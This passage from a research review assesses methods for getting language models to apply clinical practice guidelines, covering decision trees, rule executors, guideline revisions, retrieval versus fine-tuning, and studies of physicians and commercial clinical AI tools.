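### Walking the model through a decision tree

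Each condition in a guideline can become a separate step in answering a question. In their leukaemia study, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of giving GPT-4 a guideline. They scored guideline adherence from 0 to 1 by checking for key terms. The score was 0.475 with no guideline and 0.549 with retrieval from plain text. It rose to 0.631 when they preserved the guideline's tables and flowcharts and told the model to reason in four stages, and to 0.662 when they converted the guideline to a graph of decisions. The study had only 20 synthetic patients, whose descriptions came from paths through the same graph, and the set-up with four-stage reasoning changed both the text and the instructions. The results suggest that structure helps, but they don't show which part of it is responsible.

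*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a program to control the order of the steps. An LLM first converts the guideline into a decision tree, which the researchers check by hand. The program starts at the top of the tree and sends GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. When a decision depends on several criteria, the program sends a separate question for each. For example, a migraine diagnosis needs at least two of three features, so the program counts the positive answers and applies the threshold itself. It records every answer, so a doctor can see where a path went wrong.

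The researchers tested the system on 323 synthetic patients with headache, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. Its F1 score for deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist was between 0.85 and 1.00. But nearly all the patients needed a referral, including all 99 with back pain, so a system that referred everyone would score about 0.87 on headache, 0.97 on prostate cancer and 1.00 on back pain.

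The scores for choosing the correct pathway are more informative, at 0.47 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. Deng and colleagues attribute the differences to the kinds of criteria in each guideline. The headache guideline depends on the absence of certain findings, and the model often mishandled negation. The back pain guideline depends on how long symptoms have lasted, while the prostate guideline uses laboratory values, which are easier to check. Splitting a guideline into single questions prevents the model from losing its place, but every answer still depends on how it interprets the patient's notes. In the comparison with MedGuideX, a similar approach lowered a smaller model's accuracy by 13 points.

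### Giving the guideline to a rule executor

Systems such as Arden Syntax were already running guidelines as code in the 1990s, but they needed structured data as input. MedDEx, which Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a language model to produce that data from a patient's record. It runs programs each time it answers a question, whereas MedGuideX used them to create training examples.

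MedDEx has three stages. The model reads the record and fills in a fixed list of conditions, choosing from permitted values. A rule executor then calculates any derived values and follows the decision graph to one or more permitted actions. Finally, the model writes the plan, using only the guideline content for those actions. In symbols,

*s* = *ŝ* ∪ F(*e*), then *O* = R(*s*),

where *ŝ* is the set of conditions the model read directly, *e* is the raw evidence it extracted, F calculates the derived values, R is the executor and *O* is the set of permitted actions.

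For the invented patient, the model would extract her age, weight, eGFR and length of illness. The code would follow the half-dose branch and calculate 60 mg, and the model would write the recommendation. The code always checks for the kidney exception, but if the model reads her eGFR as 36 instead of 26, the code will return 120 mg every time.

All the methods in the table used Qwen3-8B. MedAgents has several copies of the model act as specialists and discuss the case. MA-RAG generates several candidate answers and searches again where they disagree. Conclusion agreement on MEGA-CDP is a judge model's rating converted to a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of cases with a correct decision.

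| Method | MEGA-CDP conclusion agreement | MEGA-CDP path similarity | MedGUIDE accuracy, % | Model calls per MEGA-CDP case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 83.17 | 77.60 | 68.77 | 1.0 |
| Guideline RAG | 76.00 | 76.95 | 51.68 | 1.0 |
| MedAgents | 77.15 | 73.72 | 69.36 | 20.5 |
| MA-RAG | 83.71 | 75.84 | 69.27 | 5.9 |
| MedDEx | 96.29 | 80.74 | 69.70 | 2.3 |

The single model did worse with retrieval, perhaps because the RAG version received only the passages its search selected, while the version without retrieval had the full guideline. According to the appendix, the single model received "the task prompt only", but all methods had the same source knowledge, and MEGA-CDP's standard task prompt includes the full guideline.

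The MedGUIDE results support this reading. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% as a single model in the MedDEx study, about the same as it scored with the correct tree in the original MedGUIDE study and far more than it scored without the tree. The single model therefore almost certainly had the guideline, and the drop with RAG shows that replacing a complete guideline with an imperfect selection lowers the score. Repeated search in MA-RAG recovered the loss on MEGA-CDP, but the score was barely higher than the single model's.

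MedDEx's 13-point advantage over the single model on MEGA-CDP is large, and it was 18 points with Llama 3.1 8B, but the benchmark suits MedDEx unusually well. Lu and colleagues compiled the executor's rules from the benchmark's own decision trees, which also determined the cases and the correct answers. If GPT-5.2 built a tree that misrepresents a guideline, MedDEx would repeat the error and still be marked correct. The case-writing instructions also required each case to state every condition on the path clearly, with exact numbers where relevant, which makes the facts easy to extract.

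On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat the next-best method by less than half a point. The rules often left several answer options open, so the model had to choose among them.

### Results on real lung cancer records

LungCURE is a harder test because its 1,000 cases come from real lung cancer records, and the reference answer is the plan the treating clinician wrote. Each case is available in Chinese and English. The system must work out the cancer's stage from its tumour (T), lymph node (N) and metastasis (M) categories, then recommend treatment. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with plan agreement scored out of 100 by a judge model. LCAgent, an earlier system, also selects the treatment branch with rules.

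| Method | Exact stage, Chinese, % | Exact stage, English, % | Plan agreement, Chinese | Plan agreement, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2.3 | 3.4 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Guideline RAG | 6.2 | 3.4 | 40.9 | 36.8 |
| LCAgent | 22.1 | 18.3 | 57.4 | 49.2 |
| MedDEx | 30.3 | 31.9 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

MedDEx was far better at staging than direct prompting, but it still got about 70% of stages wrong. Its code applies the staging rules exactly, so most of the errors probably come from the facts the model extracted, though a reference stage can also be wrong. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on English records, MedDEx got the T category right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. If these errors were independent, they would compound to leave all three categories right in 25% of cases, close to the 26.9% observed.

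Many staging errors did not change the treatment, because several stages lead to the same branch. When Qwen2.5-7B determined the stage itself, exact accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but plan agreement fell by only 1.3 points.

The form in which the model passes facts to the rule executor mattered much more. Lu and colleagues kept the executor the same and gave it progressively poorer inputs from Qwen2.5-7B. With the full system, the executor chose the treatment scenario implied by the clinician's plan in 67.0% of cases. Removing the stage calculator lowered this to 65.3%, and removing the separate request for staging evidence lowered it to 54.5%. When the executor received a free-text summary of the patient instead of fixed fields, agreement fell to 24.7%. Adding a rule executor to a system that summarises patients in prose would therefore achieve little.

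Another test measured how well a model could replace the executor when both received the same patient facts and reference stage. The code chose the clinician's scenario in 79.9% of cases, falling short of 100% partly because clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines. The model chose it in 38.3% of cases with a list of scenarios, 59.5% with the exact rules in its prompt and 58.3% when it also reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the code did (94.2%), so its remaining errors came from confusing neighbouring branches. This is close to a direct measurement of how well a model applies the rules after retrieval, at least for a small model.

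The executor also takes the place of a retrieval step by selecting the guideline text that the model uses to write the plan. It selects text by checking whether the patient meets the conditions, rather than by similarity search. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the text for all nine scenarios instead of only the selected one lowered plan agreement by 15.7 points, the largest drop from any single change.

### Costs in model calls

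*MedDM* (2023) was an early example of a tree written for a language model to follow. Longer paths through a tree require more model calls. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the model makes two calls at each branching point, one to answer the question and one to reduce the answer to yes or no. With this method, MEGA-CDP's median path of six conditions would take 12 calls. CPGPrompt needs one call per criterion, or at least six for the same path. MedDEx reads all the conditions together and averaged 2.3 calls per case.

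More calls did not produce better answers on these tests. MedAgents used about 20 calls and 211 seconds per case on MEGA-CDP, compared with 15 seconds for MedDEx. Its conclusion agreement was still lower than the single model's. In the radiology study, multi-step retrieval raised the average response time from 54 to 324 seconds. Conventional RAG still needs the fewest calls and the least time, at one call and eight seconds per MEGA-CDP case.

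These figures don't include the work of writing the rules. For MedDEx, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code, and the researchers tested and reviewed it, which they acknowledge is not independent clinical validation. Deng and colleagues also had to correct their trees, because the LLM sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required or failed to treat a time limit as a condition.

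### Guidelines that do not reduce to code

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably extract facts more accurately, which would help MedDEx, but it might also apply the rules well enough without the executor. GPT-5.4 scored 63.1% on MEGA-CDP, which suggests that frontier models still have room to improve. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 92.4% adherence with a full monograph in the Google benchmark, which accepts clinically appropriate alternatives. Determining whether the executor helps a frontier model would require testing one with and without it on the same cases.

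Missing information is a more immediate danger, because a program has to follow some branch even when the record omits a relevant fact. MedDEx can mark a few items as unknown, such as the patient's general fitness, but the tested version used default values elsewhere and never declined to answer. Its lung cancer rules check for metastases first. If the model overlooks them, the program continues to the branches for localised disease, where the last rule classifies any remaining case as operable.

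Some conditions also have no exact test. In NICE's rule on dissolving clots, code can check whether symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, but "good functional status" and "a low risk of bleeding" require a clinician's judgement. The MEGA-CDP trees understate this problem because GPT-5.2 was told to replace vague conditions with objective criteria wherever the guideline's text allowed. MedDEx leaves such judgements to the language model, and the executor then treats the model's answer as fact.

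## Revised and regional guidelines

Most tests so far used fixed guidelines, but real guidelines change, and recommendations differ between countries. Retrieval has its clearest advantage here because a hospital can replace a document in the store in a day, and the next answer can draw on the new text. A fine-tuned model keeps the old rule until someone retrains it, and a rule executor keeps it until someone rewrites the code.

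Updating the retrieval store solves only part of the problem. An answer can fail because the current rule is neither in the prompt nor in the model's memory, or because the model has the rule but misapplies it.

### A change to the blood pressure guideline

The 2025 revision of the US guideline on high blood pressure changed both the risk threshold for medication and the diseases counted in that risk. For stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89 mmHg), the 2017 edition recommended medication if the patient had cardiovascular disease or a ten-year risk of at least 10%, according to a summary by the American Heart Association (2017). That risk covered only disease caused by narrowed arteries. The August 2025 edition set the threshold at 7.5% and applied it to the risk of all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, according to the American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment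 to Guide Decision Making for Blood Pressure Management*.

The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) describes two further changes. A new calculator, PREVENT, replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations. Patients below the 7.5% threshold should now start medication if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail to bring their blood pressure below 130/80.

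Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension, whose risk is 8.4% by the new calculator and 8.1% by the old one. The old rule recommends lifestyle changes alone, and the new rule adds medication. A model that had learned the new threshold but still used the old calculator would give the right recommendation for this patient by luck, because both estimates are above 7.5%. It would choose the wrong branch for a patient whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

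A document store can also be out of date. The man's case comes from a comparison of two versions of BMJ Best Practice, the reference work used in the Google benchmark. The December 2025 version apparently still had the 10% threshold four months after the new guideline came out.

### Google's tests with revised and regional guidance

The November 2026 Google study includes two sets of scenarios to test such differences. For the first, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the US monographs. Of 283 revised topics, 140 had changes that mattered clinically, and these yielded 630 scenarios. For the second, it compared the US and international editions on 82 topics. This produced 731 pairs of scenarios, each with one reference answer for the US edition and another for the international edition. The prompt specified the region.

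The table gives average guideline adherence, in per cent, for seven Gemini models. Several entries are calculated from the gains and gaps that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| Scenarios | Unaided | Web search | Correct edition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised US guidance | 70.9 | 75.5 | 85.9 |
| Regional pairs, US version | 69.2 | 68.8 | 82.4 |
| Regional pairs, international version | 58.1 | 62.3 | 77.0 |

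When guidance had been revised, unaided models often gave the old advice. Web search added 4.6 points and closed about 16% of the shortfall, while the revised monograph added 15.0 points and closed about 52%. The models searched only once, and a single search can miss a recent revision or return pages that still describe the old rule.

A comparison with the core benchmark suggests that giving models the current text largely makes up for their outdated knowledge. On the core benchmark, the same seven models averaged 77.4% without any text and 86.9% with the correct monograph. On revised guidance, they scored 6.5 points lower without text but only one point lower with it. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ and the grader for the revised guidance also had a checklist of what had changed.

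Better search can't correct the remaining 14% of plans, because the models already had the revised monograph. Apart from grading mistakes and faulty scenarios, these errors occurred because the models misapplied the guidance. Some may come from competing branches in a long text, as on the core benchmark, but the researchers did not test whether excerpts would help with revised or regional guidance.

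The international scenarios combine both problems. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering a statin only at a risk of 10% or more, so under that edition she should not get one. Some models used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but still applied US criteria.

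The matched edition added 18.9 points on international cases, more than four times as much as web search, but almost a quarter of the plans still did not follow that edition. Unfamiliarity with foreign guidance can't fully explain these failures, because the US versions reached only 82.4% with the correct text. The scenarios depend on small differences, such as a different cut-off or first-choice drug, which a model can miss in a full monograph.

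Doctors have not checked the automated grader on either set of scenarios. Both editions also come from one publisher and mainly reflect practice in rich countries, so the results may not apply to places where certain tests and drugs are unavailable.

### Conflicts between retrieved text and learned knowledge

When retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can wrongly apply the old rule even though the new one is in the prompt, or follow an incorrect document even though it learned the right rule.

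The Google study provides clear evidence of the second mistake. All seven models scored lower with the superseded edition than they did unaided, and the wrong region's edition also lowered adherence sharply. The models were often applying the text they received, so the problem was that they lacked the right edition. Retrieval can update a model only because models tend to follow the prompt in this way.

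Similarity search does little to prevent a system from retrieving the wrong edition of a guideline. The 2017 and 2025 recommendations on blood pressure use nearly the same words, so they would get similar scores for the same question. A safer system would record each document's date and region and exclude the wrong editions before ranking the rest.

Old guideline editions sometimes need to stay available, because a doctor reviewing a past decision needs the rule that applied at the time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell editions apart, using 721 multiple-choice questions based on real differences between guideline versions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and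 the outdated one 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the current one 54.9% of the time and the outdated one 25.3%.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training text because more documents cite them. Even a recently trained model may therefore be inaccurate on a recent revision.

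Models were much worse at recalling the older versions. In another test, the researchers asked about both versions of a recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old version to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, apparently two out of 55. The test is strict because each case requires 54 answers that form a consistent pattern.

Search tools had mixed effects. With one set of tools, ToolUniverse, GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With another, Biomni, it fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1 changed by about one point in either direction. (The 79.7% starting point is higher than the 70.7% above, apparently because it leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers.)

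In one failure, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflict between the sources. If they are right, the model failed to apply the guideline, though one example doesn't show how common this is.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured whether models accept current advice and reject outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit or replacing a drug. An LLM then turned the recommendations into 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o accepted the current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only 39.5%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%.

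The researchers also calculated how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = (pairs with both versions accepted) / (pairs with at least one version accepted).

Wu and colleagues then added retrieval from a store that held only the current recommendations. The search found the right recommendation for 92% of scenarios. Retrieval made every model tested with it more likely to accept current advice, but it raised the conflict ratio from 0.45 to 0.70 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.34 to 0.40 for Ministral 8B. These two models also became worse at rejecting outdated advice. The text that contradicted the outdated advice was usually in the prompt, so in most of these errors the model failed to apply text it had been given. Wu and colleagues suggest that a passage on the same subject can encourage a model to agree with outdated advice when the difference between the versions is small.

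However, the outdated versions were invented, so models could not have learned them from earlier guidelines. The results probably reflect a tendency to agree with plausible advice more than memory of old rules. A model that agreed with everything would accept all the current advice and reject none of the outdated advice, and GPT-4o and Qwen partly fit that pattern.

The evidence that models keep using an old rule when the new one is in the prompt is weaker than the evidence that they follow a wrong document. The Google averages with the revised monograph would include any errors from keeping the old rule, but they don't separate these from other mistakes.

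### Updating models by retraining

Fine-tuning can teach a model new rules, and in one direct comparison it did so better than retrieval. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same US cancer guideline updates in several ways. They first asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct and kept only those it rejected. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write training questions about patients to whom these recommendations applied.

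The researchers tested the updated models on 1,992 cancer staging cases from a US registry. They used HealthBench Professional, a test based on real clinicians' chats, to check whether updating the models had damaged their other abilities. In the table, "matching questions" present several patients with one shared list of possible answers. RECIPE and AlphaEdit are knowledge-editing methods, which aim to change how a model responds to particular facts without broader retraining.

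| Method | Correct stage, % | Correct stage and rationale, % | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning on matching questions | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning on short-answer questions | 62.7 | 52.1 | 0.253 |
| Basic RAG | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| A second retrieval method, CARE | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
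| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

Fine-tuning on matching questions produced the largest gain in staging, with no sign of lower scores on the clinicians' chats. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B came close to GPT-5.4 on staging (65.1%), but GPT-5.4 had no special training or retrieval and scored far higher on the chats (0.538).

Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less often, so much of the gain may come from practice at staging rather than knowledge of new rules. The training questions also gave the model practice in applying recommendations to patients. The accuracy figures cannot show whether retrieval fell behind because the search missed passages or because the model misused the ones it found.

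Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so switching off the search would reverse the drop in chat scores, whereas editing can do lasting damage. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that a series of medical edits degraded both medical and non-medical knowledge. AlphaEdit caused less damage than the other editing method in that comparison, but it had the lowest chat score in the study by Huang and colleagues.

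Continued pretraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. Low-rank adapters reduce this risk because they train fewer parameters. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* cites evidence that mixing in as little as 1% of the original training data can prevent forgetting, and that some apparent forgetting is a loss of instruction-following habits rather than facts.

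Training can also target the old rule directly. Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a question *x*, a current answer *y*⁺ and an outdated answer *y*⁻, training reduces

−log σ(β[log(P(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(P(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))]),

where P₀ is the original model, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The quantity falls when the current answer becomes more likely or the outdated one less likely, relative to the original model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no separate term for the outdated answer.

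The researchers kept training each of three small models until it got every pair of recommendations right, then tested it on the patient scenarios. Llama 3 8B's conflict ratio barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.43, so memorising the rules did not ensure that the model applied them. Adding retrieval to the trained model lowered the ratio to 0.26, compared with 0.70 for retrieval alone. With both training and retrieval, Ministral 8B's ratio was 0.10. The training and the scenarios used the same 195 recommendations, so these results don't show that the benefit would extend to the next revision of the guidelines.

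The computing cost of such updates is modest. Wu and colleagues used two data-centre GPUs. Writing and checking new examples is likely to cost more, because someone has to repeat it for each revision. In the cancer study, experts reviewed a tenth of the training questions in every round, and 5.2% of those in the final audit still failed. The US guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer has four to six versions a year, so a hospital that relied on fine-tuning would have to retrain and retest its model every two or three months.

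Benchmarks also go out of date. An expert audit by Huang and colleagues found that only 43.8% of MedGUIDE's questions on this lung cancer still agreed with the latest guideline, compared with 92.2% of its liver cancer questions. Every updated version of Qwen3-4B scored lower than the unchanged model on the lung questions. A model can therefore score low on MedGUIDE because its answers follow newer guidelines than the answer key does.

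How soon training becomes outdated depends on what it teaches. A model that has memorised SOFA thresholds would need retraining if they changed. MedGuideX's training improved its ability to apply a passage it is given, and it would keep that skill if a guideline were revised.

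## Evidence from conversations, physicians and products in use

In practice, a patient's facts come out during a conversation, and a clinician decides what to do with the model's answer. Studies of conversations, physicians and commercial products are closer to care than most benchmarks, but they usually change several things at once, so they are more useful for judging a whole system than for isolating what retrieval contributes.

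### Recognising and following recommendations in conversation

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, a benchmark built from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations and had an LLM write a conversation for each, in which a simulated clinician applies that recommendation.

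The benchmark has two tests. In the detection test, a model reads the whole conversation, identifies the recommendation in it and names the guideline it comes from. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. A judge model then checks whether the reply is consistent with the recommendation. For example, one guideline recommends a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged six months or older who has no contraindication. In the adherence test, the model has to offer this advice unprompted.

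The table gives results for eight models as percentages. The last column covers 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, meaning those that could lead to severe harm within hours or days if omitted, delayed or misapplied.

| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation | Followed it, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
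| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B (medical) | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 16.7 |

Every model detected recommendations more often than it followed them, and the gap was wider for safety-critical recommendations. Tan and colleagues conclude that models have learned far more guideline content than they can apply.

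The gap probably overstates how much the models had learned but failed to apply. In the detection test, the recommendation is already in the text, so a model can find it without having learned it in training. Llama 3 8B may not have learned many of the recommendations it failed to give, and retrieval could help with those. The adherence test also requires one particular recommendation at one particular moment. Clinicians judged that nearly all the shortened conversations led up to the recommendation reasonably well, but a different reply, such as another question about symptoms, might also have been appropriate.

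The judge model was also sometimes too lenient. It passed a GPT-4o reply that mentioned immunotherapy in general, although the guideline recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp. Across the tasks, its agreement score with clinicians ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison between models is more informative than the size of the gap between detection and adherence. DeepSeek-R1 detected 10 percentage points more of the recommendations than GPT-5 but followed 13 points fewer, so a model that recognises more guidance does not necessarily follow more of it. CPGBench cannot measure how often models know a recommendation but fail to apply it. That would require a version of the adherence test with the recommendation in the prompt, as in the tests with oracle context.

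The conversations also only approximate real ones. Clinicians found something partly unreasonable in just over half of the conversations they reviewed, such as too little explanation of a treatment's risks.

### Prostate screening compared with junior clinicians

Tung (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, tested a system that decides whether a man should have a PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. The system, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, first extracts the man's age and other illnesses and estimates whether he will live another ten years. If that is unlikely, or if he is above an age limit, it recommends no test. Otherwise it searches the European and American guidelines, generates an answer from each and combines the two.

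Five junior clinicians, three of them training in urology, gave recommendations for 44 fictional patients. They answered first from memory and then with any references they wanted. The system ran five times on the same cases and was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the clinicians from memory and 74.1% with references.

The comparison favoured the system in some ways. The clinicians averaged 28 seconds per case with references, only five seconds longer than without, so they can hardly have consulted guidelines of 239 and 47 pages in any depth. An answer counted as correct if it matched either guideline, and when the guidelines differed, the system gave both recommendations. Tung did not test the system without retrieval, and the life-expectancy calculator also contributed to its answers, so the result does not show how much retrieval added.

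The system got the same two cases wrong in all five runs. In one, the life-expectancy step ruled out a 72-year-old with strong risk factors for prostate cancer before any search took place. The other patient was a 55-year-old with a PSA level of 2.8 ng/mL, which is normal. The search found the right European passage, which gave the usual threshold as 3.0 and advised repeating the test after a few weeks if the level was "moderately elevated", up to 10. The model treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended a repeat test. The search also found the right American advice, to screen every two to four years, but the model made the same mistake about the level. Better search could not have prevented this error, because the model already had the threshold and failed to compare the patient's result with it.

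### Physicians who saw AI advice

In their November 2026 study, Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested whether AI advice improved physicians' plans. Nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience after training, worked through 200 scenarios, with one physician per scenario. The physician wrote a management plan with ordinary references available, then read the AI's recommendation and could revise the plan. The automated grader from the core benchmark scored both versions. The table gives guideline adherence as a percentage.

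| Setting | Scenarios | Before AI advice | After AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61 | 74 |
| Emergency or general inpatient care | 52 | 52 | 73 |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30 | 60 |
| All | 200 | 50.5 | 70.0 |

The physicians gained most on specialist cases, where they had the least experience. Overall, 51 plans moved to a better grade and six to a worse one. One physician rejected advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test. But in 4% of scenarios, physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment after reading the advice.

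Retrieval probably accounts for little of this gain. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, which searched the web, wrote four draft plans and merged them into one. On the core benchmark, web search helped even less than merging drafts, so most of the useful advice probably came from what the model had learned in training. Measuring retrieval's share would require a second group of physicians given advice from the same model without search.

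Some of the gain may have come from physicians taking a second look at their plans rather than from the AI advice, because no comparison group revised plans without it. Most revisions were also additions, which tend to raise the grader's score. Busy physicians write short notes and spread tests over several visits, whereas a model can easily list every test. Bergamaschi and colleagues checked the grader only against ratings of AI-written plans, so it may be less accurate on plans that physicians wrote.

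### Comparisons of whole products

Two studies from June 2026 compared commercial clinical tools with general models and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine*. They tested three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two tools designed for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) on 600 questions. Of these, 500 came from two public benchmarks and 100 were based on physicians' real queries.

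The general models did better on all three sets. On questions in the style of the US licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. For the real queries, three of 12 physicians rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it.

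OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted, arguing that the public benchmark questions were probably in the general models' training data. It also alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system for a product of their own. UpToDate said that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. Two outside experts told Spichak that the physicians' ratings were the most compelling part of the study. Those ratings avoid most of the problem of training-data contamination, though the full set of questions is not public.

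In the second study, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians did not know which system had written each answer, and their specialties matched the questions. The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

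OpenEvidence scored +24.7% for accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also ranked first for usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller on HealthBench questions and among physicians who did not have an OpenEvidence account. None of the researchers worked for the company, but it collected the data and ran the survey. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 1.2% completed the evaluation.

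The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real queries from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while they took their own from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may ask different tools different questions, so each set could favour the kind of system it came from.

Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their underlying models, training, document stores, instructions and layout. In the cardiology study described earlier, retrieval more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score, but the model still scored well below GPT-4o without retrieval. Retrieval may likewise improve a clinical product that still loses to a stronger general model.

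It is unclear whether the product results are evidence about retrieval or fine-tuning. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes OpenEvidence as retrieval from curated sources, while Spichak describes it as a language model trained on medical literature. heise's *Medicine* reports that makers of such tools advertise both specialised training data and retrieval. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the general models could also search the web, so OpenEvidence's lead over them does not show the effect of adding retrieval.

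Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy. These results are a reason for caution about the many guideline studies that rely on a judge model, including the benchmark part of the NYU study.

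Newer products have replaced the tested versions. TechTarget reports that a later OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions correctly on a licensing-exam benchmark, where Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. These scores are now too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate the systems.

### What clinicians ask

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. These clinicians sent the AI tool OpenEvidence about 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. In the American Medical Association survey reported in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the most common use was summarising research and standards of care.

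Of the OpenEvidence queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Multi-step questions may be common, since choosing a treatment often means following a guideline's conditions. But the categories describe only a query's purpose, so they can't show how many steps it takes to answer. For example, a request for a standard drug dose can also be a treatment question.

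Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the clinician's field, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Clinicians asking outside their field are less likely to notice when an answer follows the wrong branch of a guideline. Links to sources only partly solve this problem. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the study, cites the *JAMA* editorial's warning that a citation doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

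### Errors and outcomes in live care

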